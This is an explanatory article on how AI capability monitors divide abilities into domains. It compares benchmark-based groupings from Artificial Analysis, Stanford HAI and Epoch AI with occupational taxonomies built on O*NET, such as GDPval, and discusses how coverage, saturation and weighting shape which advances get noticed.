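# How to divide AI capabilities into domains for monitoring

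## What it means to divide AI capabilities into domains

AI capability monitoring means tracking what AI systems can do and how that changes. Developers use it to decide whether a new model is safe to release, and governments use it to judge where rules may be needed. The people doing the monitoring must decide early which kinds of ability to track. They usually list domains, such as mathematics, programming or biology, choose tests for each, and report the results by domain. Several such lists are in use, and they differ considerably in which abilities they include and how they separate them, which affects which advances are noticed.

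### Why a monitor has to sample

Most monitoring concerns general-purpose AI, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. Nobody can list all of those tasks, and testing even the listed ones costs money. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates a task's difficulty by how long people take to finish it, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Somebody therefore has to do the task first, or METR has to estimate the time, as it did for the longest tasks in its November 2026 update. To find out whether models could do its own staff's jobs, the research institute Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and concluded "not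 yet", as Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. How far that conclusion applies to the institute's work as a whole depends on how well the 11 tasks represent it.

The choice of domains matters because a system's abilities do not all rise together, so a chess test is a poor substitute for a chemistry test. Researchers describe such a system as having a jagged profile, meaning that it is strong in some domains and weak in others that people would find no harder. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes "pockets" of high competence and "holes" of high error. It cites a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which AI help substantially improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar.

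The weaknesses in AI capabilities also change over time. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues could still point to models that achieved gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but failed to count the objects in a picture. By November, *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) found that the gaps in Anthropic's newest model were explained by taste and judgment, and no longer by simple errors. Mollick had the model rebuild a famously hard 1941 literature course as a website. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the model did not identify the problem. METR's staff had a similar result when they asked models to design new AI evaluations and judged none of the designs useful.

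AI performance can also be uneven within what looks like a single skill. OpenAI estimated that between August and mid-October 2026 its coding agents succeeded without human help at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs and 25% of the work of writing code to run and serve finished models (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). A monitor with one domain called "AI engineering" could report either number, depending on which test it used.

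One explanation is how developers allocate training effort. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) models training as a fixed amount of adjustment shared among many abilities. It proves that if the adjustment stays concentrated on some abilities, the gains must differ by at least a certain amount. This is a theorem about a model of training, not a measurement, but it fits the record. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Tasks that a computer can check are also the easiest to turn into tests, so a monitor who picks tasks for ease of testing will sample most heavily where training works best and will probably overrate the system everywhere else.

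### The terms

A capability is something an AI system can do under suitable conditions, whether or not it tends to do it. A model that could write a computer virus but refuses still has the capability. The conditions need to be stated, and *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) includes among them the system's settings, the tools it may use and any limit on how much text it may produce. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) treats a capability as a property of the system that stays the same whatever mix of tasks the tester picks, unlike a score, which falls when the tester adds harder questions.

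A domain is a category of AI capabilities that is monitored as a unit. A taxonomy is the whole classification of capabilities into domains, often with several levels. Domains in a taxonomy may overlap. For example, debugging a program that analyses DNA belongs under both programming and biology. A partition is a taxonomy in which every capability falls in exactly one domain. Granularity is how fine or coarse the domains are; "science" is a much coarser domain than "predicting the shape of a protein". Many taxonomies also have a residual category, such as "other", for capabilities that fit nowhere else.

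Tests with the same label do not always belong in the same domain. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) warns that two benchmarks (standard sets of test questions with a scoring rule) may both be described as measuring reasoning but do so in incompatible ways. It also separates the capability from the medium of the test, since an evaluator can test reasoning with written puzzles or with pictures. A taxonomy that lists "vision" next to "reasoning" mixes media with capabilities.

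### Coverage, and an example with twelve tasks

Coverage is the share of a taxonomy's categories that at least one test reaches:

coverage = (number of categories reached by at least one test) ÷ (number of all categories)

This treats every category as equally important. If some matter more, the monitor gives each a weight and adds up weights instead of counting:

weighted coverage = (total weight of the categories reached) ÷ (total weight of all categories)

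The weights might stand for economic value, for the severity of a possible harm, or for how central an ability is to the rest. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) argues for unequal weights in the related business of scoring general intelligence. It takes them from research on which human abilities are most central, and then checks how far the results change when the weights do. (The word "coverage" has another use, which can confuse. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) it means the share of test items that demand a given ability.)

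Suppose there are only twelve tasks, numbered 1 to 12, and tests exist for 1, 2, 5 and 9. Coverage then depends on how the monitor groups the tasks.

| Grouping | Categories | Categories reached | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three consecutive groups of four | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| Six consecutive pairs | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| Twelve single tasks | 12 | 4 | 33% |
| {1, 2, 5, 9}, {3, 4, 6, 7}, {8, 10, 11, 12} | 3 | 1 | 33% |

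Every row has the same four tests. In the top three rows, only the granularity changes, and coverage falls from complete to a third. The bottom row has the same number and size of categories as the top row, but the boundaries are different, so all four tests fall into one category.

Random grouping would almost never produce the result in the bottom row. Of the 5,775 ways to split twelve tasks into three groups of four, 3,360 give 100% coverage with the existing tests, 2,380 give 67%, and only 35 give 33%. But people usually put similar tasks together. If tasks 1, 2, 5 and 9 are the ones whose answers a computer can check, a monitor who sorts tasks by how checkable they are will arrive at the grouping in that row.

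Weights can change the coverage figure as much as boundaries can. If the pair {11, 12} has a weight of 5 and the other five pairs have a weight of 1 each, the tests cover 3 out of a total weight of 10, or 30%. If {1, 2} has the weight of 5 instead, weighted coverage is 70%. Overlap also matters, because one test can count toward more than one domain. With the domains {1 to 5}, {5 to 9} and {9 to 12}, the tests for tasks 5 and 9 would be enough for 100% coverage.

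A coverage figure therefore means little until its author also gives the categories and weights. Even then, eight of the twelve tasks could be untested when the top row shows "100%".

### Three ways to miss an advance

The simplest failure is a category with no test. Under the six pairs, no test covers {3, 4}, {7, 8} or {11, 12}. This is the least harmful of the three failures because anyone can see the gap on the list, and the monitor can close it by adding a test.

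A capability with no category is a worse problem. If a system learns an unlisted thirteenth task, no figure in the table changes, because the formula counts only the listed categories. Adding a residual category gives the new task a place but does little to reveal it. If the monitor labels tasks 9 to 12 "other", the test for task 9 is enough to mark "other" as covered, and a thirteenth task could join that group without changing any number.

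A category can also be so broad that its average hides a change. Suppose a system's success rate on one task jumps from 10% to 90% and nothing else changes. The average rises by 20 points in a category of four equally weighted tasks, but by only 2 points in a category of forty, which most people would attribute to noise. OpenAI's two figures for its coding agents average 52%, which doesn't describe their performance on either kind of work.

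A broad score can even misrank AI agents on the ability it is meant to measure. Tešić and colleagues reanalysed a contest in which 23 teams entered AI agents into simulated social situations meant to test cooperation. They found that some agents were better at cooperating than agents with higher overall scores. The top entries were more likely to score highly in situations that did not call for cooperation, and the contest's organisers reported that the winner had used hard-coded rules for particular environments.

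Splitting broad categories into narrower ones creates more categories with no test. In the example, it reduces coverage from 100% to 33%. Splitting can also lead to bad comparisons between domains. As Tešić and colleagues point out, a system that scores 30% in one domain and 80% in another is not necessarily better at the second, because the questions there may be easier. More tests would help with both problems, but not with a capability that has no category.

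### Why no classification is neutral

A result by the physicist and philosopher Satosi Watanabe suggests that a monitor can't find the right boundaries between domains just by grouping similar capabilities together. His "theorem of the ugly duckling", published in 1969, is about predicates, which are descriptions that can be true of a thing, such as "is white". As Blumson (2022) states the theorem in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, any two different things share the same number of possible predicates as any other two. If similarity is a matter of how many predicates two things share, then an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as one swan is to another. Watanabe recognized that this conclusion depends on that assumption about similarity as well as on the theorem.

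The philosopher Nelson Goodman had a quicker version, which treats every possible set of things as a property that its members share. The twelve tasks form 4,095 different non-empty sets. Tasks 1 and 2 are both in 1,024 of them, because each of the other ten tasks can be either in or out, which gives 2^10 combinations. The number is the same for tasks 1 and 12, and for any other pair, so by this count no two tasks belong together more than any other two.

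The way out is to deny that all properties count equally. Blumson defends a version in which resemblance still depends on shared properties, but each property is weighted by how natural or important it is. Whoever monitors AI must still decide which properties of a task are important, such as the knowledge it requires, the wage it pays, or the damage it could do. In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) classed his theorem as a kind of relativity that comes from logic and language.

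For a given monitoring purpose, some classifications will still work better than others, and evidence can show which. Some properties may also be natural in Blumson's sense, in which case a classification could follow real divisions in the subject. Psychologists perhaps have the best case for having found such divisions, because they derived their categories from statistics on test scores. But those scores came from humans, on tests that researchers chose.

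So it helps to ask what question a list of domains was made to answer. The competing starting points are benchmarks, jobs, human mental abilities and possible harms. Researchers built benchmarks largely to find out which of two models is better, and Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* merges many of them into one scale for comparing models over time. The US government's O*NET database lists the tasks and work activities in each occupation, which a monitor can use to ask how much of each job AI could do. Psychologists studied how mental abilities differ between people and relate to each other. Their work led to Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory (CHC), a hierarchical model from which *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes ten domains. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) likewise compares AI systems with people on ten cognitive faculties. The fourth approach starts from what could go badly wrong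 and derives domains from threat models, each of which describes how a capability could lead to a specific harm, including who would act and what they would need.

The same ability can fall into a different category under each way of dividing capabilities. For example, skill at finding flaws in software can be treated as a score on a security benchmark, part of a security analyst's job, a mixture of reasoning and stored knowledge, or a step towards a cyberattack.

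## Dividing by existing benchmarks

The quickest way to get a list of domains is to collect existing benchmarks and group them by subject. This produces categories such as coding, mathematics, science and computer use, each with data available from the start. Many developers and outside testers run the same benchmarks, so monitors can compare scores across models and, as long as a benchmark stays unchanged, over time.

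New tests are also easy to add, because nobody has to survey an occupation or settle on a theory of intelligence first. Epoch AI's public collection of results started with two benchmarks, one of difficult science questions and one of competition mathematics. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on that collection, now uses 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Almost none of them concerned cybersecurity, so Epoch AI brought in 34 more for a separate cybersecurity index, according to its *Domain-specific ECI*.

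Researchers can also use benchmark scores to check the categories. If two benchmarks belong in one domain, models that rank high on one should usually rank high on the other. Someone who bases domains on job descriptions or possible harms can't run that check until tests for those domains exist.

### How current monitors group their tests

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, publishes an Intelligence Index that averages nine tests in four categories. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the weights for version 5, which came out in October 2026 and had a small update in November. The technical chapter of the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), has a broader scope.

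| Monitor | Categories | Category weights |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Knowledge work; coding; science; general | 25% each |
| Stanford HAI | Language; image and video; reasoning; specific domains (software, mathematics, finance, law); AI agents; robotics and autonomous motion | None |
| Epoch AI | One general scale, plus separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity | None |

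Four tests each make up 15% of the Artificial Analysis index: AA-Briefcase (business projects that span several simulated weeks), FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to open-source software), Terminal-Bench-Science (research workflows) and AA-Omniscience (factual recall, with credit for not inventing answers). Terminal-Bench 4.0 (jobs done by typing commands to a computer), CritPt v2 (research-level physics) and HLE-Diamond (expert exam questions) make up 10% each. AutomationBench-AA (office workflows across several apps) and GDP.pdf (questions about long professional documents) make up 5% each. The index is mostly English text. Artificial Analysis tests speech, visual reasoning and other languages separately, and also publishes indices for professions such as law and finance.

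In that list, Epoch AI sorts its 59 benchmarks by where the scores come from, not by domain. The scores for 13 come from its own testing, 32 from outside leaderboards and 14 from developers' reports. For mathematics and software engineering, it then estimates each model's ability again using only the relevant benchmarks.

Organizations sometimes put the same benchmark in different domains. Stanford HAI's chapter lists Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert-vetted questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities, under "General Reasoning". Artificial Analysis had it under "Scientific Reasoning" in January 2026, according to a list by Vyas. In October the company replaced it with a refined version, HLE-Diamond, and put that under "General". Half the questions in HLE-Diamond test reasoning and half test knowledge, so none of these choices is clearly wrong. Stanford HAI also puts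 MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects, under "Language".

These choices affect what a reader would notice. Stanford HAI's technical chapter has no cybersecurity section and puts its one hacking benchmark, CyBench, among the tests of AI agents. Artificial Analysis counts the security tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 as coding. If a new model were much better at hacking, the improvement would look like progress in agents at Stanford and in coding at Artificial Analysis, and only Epoch AI would report it as cybersecurity.

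### What researchers have built tests for

Monitors mostly choose from tests that other people have made, so their categories depend on what researchers chose to test. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. These came from an initial set of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of them and 2020 to 2024 for the rest. A keyword search reduced the set to 2,189 papers, an AI model narrowed it to 522, and 29 experts read those to select the final 445.

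For each benchmark, the reviewers recorded the phenomenon it was meant to measure, the task, the scoring method and the claims its makers drew from the results. For the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the score is the share of answers that exactly match the correct ones. Two reviewers independently read each of 46 papers. Their agreement averaged 0.524, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the percentages that follow are approximate.

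Reasoning was the most common phenomenon, at 18.5% of the benchmarks (about 82 papers). Alignment accounted for 8.1% and code generation for 5.7%. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the test measures the ability it is named for (construct validity), and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area.

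The review excludes benchmarks that companies released without formal peer review, and it ends before the release of any test in the current Artificial Analysis index. It is therefore better evidence about the field's general practices than about the tests that monitors now use. Still, a monitor who takes a domain from a benchmark's title often relies on a definition that other researchers dispute.

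### Tests follow what is easy to score

If every category comes from a test, coverage is 100% by construction, however little of what AI can do the tests reach.

For *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), published in 2022, Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford worked in the opposite order. They first listed the scenarios, or uses of a language model, that seemed worth testing, then selected a feasible subset and pointed out what was missing, such as question answering in neglected dialects of English. Measured against such a list, coverage can fall below 100%, and readers can see which uses are untested.

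Benchmark collections probably leave out some kinds of tasks systematically. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of benchmarks used exact matching for at least part of the score, which requires questions with a known answer. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that most tests still set narrow tasks, such as fixing a bug or solving a mathematics problem. It suggests tracking, for example, whether AI could talk a less-skilled technician through repairing a factory machine. Stanford HAI considers tests underdeveloped for robotics, for several AI agents working together, and for people working with AI. Physical tasks are especially hard to standardise because the surroundings and hardware vary and there are many acceptable ways to do the job.

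Testers can now score more kinds of work, though. AA-Briefcase has AI judges compare two pieces of work for the quality of their analysis and presentation, which exact matching cannot do. But the scoring method can affect which tests look alike. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how the models ranked. Among the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests), sharing a scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they divided the formats only into AI-judged and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526, and sharing a concept no longer predicted greater similarity. A monitor who groups tests by how their scores move together could therefore end up with a domain defined by the use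 of AI judges rather than by a capability.

### What "reasoning" covers

"Reasoning" is the most popular label and one of the least informative. Stanford HAI's "General Reasoning" group contains graduate-level science questions, abstract puzzles, college-level questions with images, and Humanity's Last Exam. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* gives each test several tags, and eight of the nine tests in the index have the tag "Reasoning", including AA-Omniscience, which the page describes as a measure of factual recall and hallucination.

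Desai and colleagues tested whether such labels mark distinct capabilities. They sorted the capability benchmarks into four concepts, including reasoning and knowledge, using HELM's categories where they could. If reasoning and knowledge were distinct, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark would, but often they did not. Of the four concepts, only summarization was distinct from the others.

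The researchers then tried to predict which individual questions a model would get right. For each pair of benchmarks, they compared predictions based on one ability score for both benchmarks with predictions based on a separate score for each. They measured accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Separate scores improved accuracy by an average of 0.011 when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other tested knowledge, and by 0.016 when both tested reasoning. Separating reasoning from knowledge therefore improved predictions no more than separating one reasoning benchmark from another.

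Whether a monitor should merge the two depends on why their scores move together. Epoch AI points out that scores do so across many domains. The cause may be an underlying general ability, somewhat like IQ in people, or developers may work on each domain separately and make sure that every new model improves in all of them. In the second case the abilities are distinct, and the correlation would break as soon as a developer neglected one domain or concentrated on another. Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability from their comparisons, so their results can't show which explanation is right. The results are a good reason to distrust the labels, but a weaker reason to stop testing the abilities separately.

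The study also shows how scores can correct a benchmark's category. BBQ is meant to measure social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to their rankings on other bias benchmarks. Several developers report no other bias benchmark, so a monitor who relied on their reports could have a "bias" domain that mainly tracked reasoning.

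### When a test wears out

A benchmark saturates when models score so high that it can no longer tell them apart. Epoch AI estimates that this usually takes one to three years, and Stanford HAI reports that tests meant to last for years now saturate in months. The formula behind Epoch AI's index shows what happens to the scores:

predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α controls how steeply the score rises as capability increases. If α is 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and improving by two units takes it to 88%. A model that starts four units above the difficulty scores 98%, and the same improvement takes it only to 99.8%. The second model has improved just as much, but its score barely changes.

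Saturation can then remove a domain from the list. Artificial Analysis dropped MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from its index in August 2025. In January 2026 it dropped AIME 2025, another mathematics test that the best models had largely mastered. The index has had no test devoted to mathematics since. HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science still include some mathematics, but gains in mathematics affect the index only through those tests' overall scores.

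When a test saturates, a monitor loses the whole domain only if nobody replaces the test, or if the monitor decides that something else is a better use of the space in its index. Stanford HAI and Epoch AI, for example, both still track mathematics, with harder tests such as FrontierMath.

### Revising the categories, and what it costs

Defenders of this approach can reply that a monitor can revise its categories as fast as its tests. In June 2026, for example, Artificial Analysis raised the weight of "Agents" from 25% to 34% to put more emphasis on tasks that models carry out with tools. In October it renamed "Agents" to "Knowledge Work" and "Scientific Reasoning" to "Science", and moved GDP.pdf from "General" to "Knowledge Work". A monitor tied to a fixed theory of abilities or an official list of occupations would find it harder to react so quickly.

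However, scores from before and after a revision are not comparable. GPT-5.2 at its highest setting scored 73 on version 3 of the index, as the news site Aigazine reported, and 51 on version 4, although only the tests had changed. By November 2026, none of the ten tests in the January index remained in its original form. Only four tests carried over unchanged from the last version before October, and they make up 35% of the weight in version 5. The "Science" category contains no test in the form it had under "Scientific Reasoning" a month earlier. Joining the scores for these two categories into one trend line would mean comparing exam questions and physics problems with research workflows and a revised, harder set of physics problems.

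Even small revisions to a benchmark can change scores. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) updated the AI models that grade some of its tests, along with one of the tests, and scores rose slightly.

The obvious remedy is to run older models on the new tests, which takes time and money. Raschka (2026) found that, of the 110 AI models in his online gallery, 87 had a page on the Artificial Analysis site but only 15 had a version 5 total on November 2. He keeps the old and new scores in separate fields so that nobody mistakes a change of tests for a change in a model.

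Epoch AI's solution takes fewer resources. It keeps old benchmarks such as GSM8K and MMLU in its index after they saturate, and uses models tested on both old and new benchmarks to work out how much harder the new ones are. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which puts models from different years on one scale. This largely restores a continuous time series for general capability and can help detect when progress speeds up.

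Epoch AI scales its mathematics and software indices to rise at the same overall pace as its general index. These indices can show that a model is unusually good at mathematics for its general level, or that mathematics scores have suddenly jumped, but not whether mathematics has improved faster than software engineering over several years. That comparison is one of the main things a monitor would want to learn by dividing capabilities into domains.

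Another option is to store every test result and treat the categories as labels that can change later. Martínez-Plumed, Hernández-Orallo and Gómez (2020), in *Tracking AI*, designed such a database for the European Commission. They held that there is "no single true hierarchy" of tasks and abilities, so the database lets a task belong to several hierarchies at once. A monitor who adopts new categories can then sort the old results into them. But if a new category needs tests that the old models never took, someone has to run those tests while the models are still available. Martínez-Plumed and his colleagues also warned that many tracking projects lose money or popularity and soon stop.

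## Dividing by the tasks people do at work

A list of domains drawn from benchmarks can only reveal gaps among abilities that someone has already thought to test. Government statisticians drew up lists of occupations to describe the labour market, so the strengths of AI systems had no influence on those categories. AI researchers mostly use O\*NET, which the US Department of Labor maintains.

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, chose O\*NET for this independence and sorted tasks from 43 benchmarks into its categories. Management accounted for only 1.4% of the benchmark tasks, although 88% of management work is digital. A monitor who took a list of domains from those benchmarks would have had little reason to look for management.

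A monitor can also weight occupational categories by number of jobs or by wages, because O\*NET uses the same job codes as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes how many people work in each occupation and what they earn. The same figures help it estimate a capability's economic effect. If an AI system learns to prepare tax returns, the monitor can look up who does that work now, how many of them there are and what they earn, but it can't make such an estimate from a higher score on physics questions.

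### How O\*NET divides work

O\*NET has two separate trees of categories, one for jobs and one for work activities. The job tree runs from broad job families down to short statements of what workers do. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) counted 18,796 of these task statements in version 30.2. The activity tree groups the same work by type of activity, regardless of job title.

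| Tree | Level | Categories | Example for an accountant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Job family | 23 | Business and financial operations |
| Jobs | Occupation | 1,016 | Accountants and auditors |
| Jobs | Task statement | 18,796 | Prepare adjusting journal entries |
| Activities | General group | 4 | Mental processes |
| Activities | Subgroup | 9 | Information and data processing |
| Activities | Generalized activity | 41 | Analyzing data or information |
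| Activities | Detailed activity | About 2,000 | Analyzing business or financial data |

The other three general groups of activities are information input, work output and interacting with others. O\*NET also has an intermediate level between the generalized and detailed activities.

Accountants have a single place in the job tree, but they are spread across the activity tree, because they also use computers, keep records and talk to clients. O\*NET records how important each of the 41 generalized activities is in each occupation. Wang and colleagues used those scores to give the activities weights of their own:

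effective employment in an activity = sum over all occupations of (number of workers × importance of the activity in that occupation)

Suppose there are 1,000 accountants, for whom analyzing data has an importance of 0.9, and 3,000 nurses, for whom it has an importance of 0.5. Effective employment for analyzing data is then 900 + 1,500 = 2,400. Each nurse also adds to the total for every other activity that matters in nursing, so effective employment is not a head count.

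Most of the data come from surveys. The Department of Labor's contractors sample workplaces and ask workers to rate how relevant, important and frequent each task is in their job. Occupational experts give the ratings when workers are hard to reach, and trained analysts rate the abilities a job requires. New versions of the database come out several times a year, but each updates only some occupations, so the ratings for others can be years old.

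### GDPval: from sectors to finished work

OpenAI built the best-known AI test based on these categories, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). *GDPval* assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most people in it, then selected the five digital occupations with the highest total pay in each sector, except retail, which has four. An occupation counted as digital if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its work, with each task weighted by its survey ratings. GPT-4o labelled each O\*NET task as digital or not.

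Choosing occupations within sectors has some odd effects. Private detectives represent retail. Concierges, who earn $1.8 billion a year in total, are included under real estate, while professional services is limited to five occupations even though its fifth, project management specialists, earns $109 billion. Wages determine which occupations are included, but not how much each one counts. Each occupation supplies the same number of tasks to the public part of the test, so software developers and concierges count equally in the average score, even though software developers earn about 133 times as much in total.

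The tasks came from people with at least four years' experience in the occupation, and 14 on average. Each expert wrote a request based on real work, usually with reference files, and produced the document, spreadsheet or other product requested. They also matched the request to O\*NET's task statements. One task is to draw up a plan of a touring band's stage equipment, and another is to write a guide to handling reservations at a private golf club in Hawaii. At least three reviewers checked each task. The full set has 1,320 tasks, of which OpenAI published 220. Half the tasks in the full set would take a professional four hours or more.

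Other professionals from the same occupation compared unlabeled work from an AI system and the human expert, and chose the better one or called a tie. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and two graders of the same work agreed 71% of the time. In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. A 2026 poster on *GDPval* by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues reports roughly 74% for the top model.

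The newest GDPval scores come from a version run by Artificial Analysis, in which a panel of judges compares models with one another. *GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI's July announcement of the model, gives a rating from this version instead of a win rate against experts. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's later announcement of GPT-6 Astra included no GDPval score.

Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest rating on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, at 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. The margins of error are about 26 points either way, so these three are level. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which only the difference between two ratings matters, and Artificial Analysis fixes the scale by setting DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. By the usual Elo formula, judges should prefer Claude Opus 5.5's work to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's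 about 82% of the time.

According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the previous version anchored its scale to human professional work. Now that the anchor is a model, the ratings still rank AI systems on work-like tasks, but they no longer show how those systems compare with the people who do the work. That comparison was a large part of the reason for using occupations.

### From a win rate to time and money

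Because the experts reported how long each task takes, Patwardhan and colleagues could estimate what a capability is worth. They imagined an expert who lets a model try a task once, reviews the result, and does the task from scratch if the model's version is not good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

M is the model's working time, R is the expert's review time, w is the share of tasks on which the model's work beats the human's, and H is the time the expert would need without help. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109 minutes. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, and its work beat the human's on 39% of tasks, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404), or about 360 minutes. That makes the expert 1.12 times as fast. Dividing H by M alone would have given a 90-fold gain.

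Under this formula, the model saves time only if w × H is greater than M + R. With these averages, it must win at least 28% of the time. GPT-4o won 12.5% of the time, so using it would have slowed the expert down.

The calculation leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. When graders looked again at GPT-5's losing entries, they rated about 3% of them catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a mistaken diagnosis. A monitor can still use this kind of estimate to say when an advance starts to matter economically, which depends as much on how long the work takes to check as on the model.

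### Sorting conversations into tasks

Anthropic uses O\*NET to study what people already do with AI. Its Economic Index began in 2025 with a paper by Kunal Handa and colleagues, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, which covered more than four million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. The Index measures use, not capability, so a task that nobody asks Claude to do won't appear in it, even if Claude could do the task well.

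An AI model matches each conversation to a task, inside a system that hides individual conversations from the researchers. The model cannot easily compare a conversation with nearly 20,000 task statements at once, so the researchers first grouped similar statements into a hierarchy. The model picks the broad group that fits best, then a narrower group within it, and finally a single task. That task links the conversation to an occupation. Software development and writing made up nearly half of all use, and in about 36% of occupations, people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks.

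A conversation that matches no statement gets the label "none". The size of this category shows how much use the taxonomy fails to describe, but not what that use consists of. Conversations that match a statement but aren't work are a harder problem. For example, someone writing a novel for pleasure can be counted with professional writers. The January 2026 edition of the Index tries to separate these cases by also classifying conversations as work, coursework or personal use.

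### An American list that changes slowly

O\*NET describes American jobs, and GDPval also selects sectors by their share of US GDP. The same procedure would produce different domains in a country with more farming and less finance. Monitors elsewhere can repeat it using other occupational classifications, but the results will not be comparable without a crosswalk between the classifications.

New kinds of work also take time to enter the list. The job codes that O\*NET shares with other US statistics date from a 2018 revision. When Patwardhan and colleagues looked for task ratings, they found 36 detailed occupations with none in either of the two versions they checked. One was software developers, although they earn more in total than any other occupation in the professional services sector, and few occupations have changed more because of AI. The researchers had to count how often each task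 appeared in the list instead, which gives a routine chore as much weight as the core of the job.

Residual categories partly make up for this delay by covering jobs that fit nowhere else in their field. GDPval started from 831 occupations in US wage data and dropped all 70 of these "All Other" groups. One of them, "Computer Occupations, All Other", includes penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their own systems. GDPval therefore excluded the occupation closest to offensive hacking before considering its pay or importance. Information security analysts have their own category and were eligible, but they were not among the top five occupations in their sector.

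Hua and colleagues accept that O\*NET describes work at a high level of abstraction and has the limits of any occupational classification. They therefore use work activities, which should go out of date more slowly than occupations. They removed occupations that need little preparation and some statements outside their scope, used software to group 8,372 of the remaining statements into 108 clusters, and reviewed the clusters by hand to produce 18 work activities, including analysis, design, inspection, record-keeping and teaching. A new occupation may well combine such activities in a new way, and a monitor could then classify its tasks without waiting for a new job code. Hua and colleagues expect to refine or replace the list as better records of actual workflows appear.

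Coarse activities also have boundary problems. Two independent reviewers matched all 18 labels to the right groups of tasks once they had the definitions, but the distinction between record-keeping and carrying out a set procedure remained weak. Hua and colleagues also began by excluding jobs that need little preparation, which removed about a third of O\*NET's statements.

### Work outside the paid economy

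O\*NET covers paid, legal work, and it matters whether an activity outside that boundary has no category or is just given too little weight. Unpaid parenting is underweighted. Its tasks are on the list because childcare workers do much the same for a wage, but weighting tasks by wages undercounts them. Friendship has no close paid equivalent, so an AI system that became a much better companion would change little in an occupational taxonomy.

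Crime shows the difference most clearly. One O\*NET task is to find weaknesses in security systems through penetration tests, and someone who breaks into computer networks needs the same skill. Weighting tasks by wages values this skill by what security staff earn, not by the damage an attacker could do with it. Occupational lists can record many dangerous skills because lawful jobs also use them, but a monitor who ranks domains by wages could still put those skills near the bottom.

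### Whether tasks add up to a job

Economists often treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks, and a taxonomy based on task statements makes it easy to estimate how much of a job AI can do by adding up the tasks it can do. This estimate may be wrong when the tasks depend on each other, so AI that can do 80% of an accountant's tasks may not be able to do 80% of the job. Suppose a piece of work needs five steps in a row and an AI system gets each one right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets all five right only 59% of the time.

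A list of tasks also leaves out some of the work in a job. GDPval gives the model the full context in its instructions, and it excludes work that depends heavily on tacit knowledge or on communication between people. To test how much the context mattered, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find particular data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

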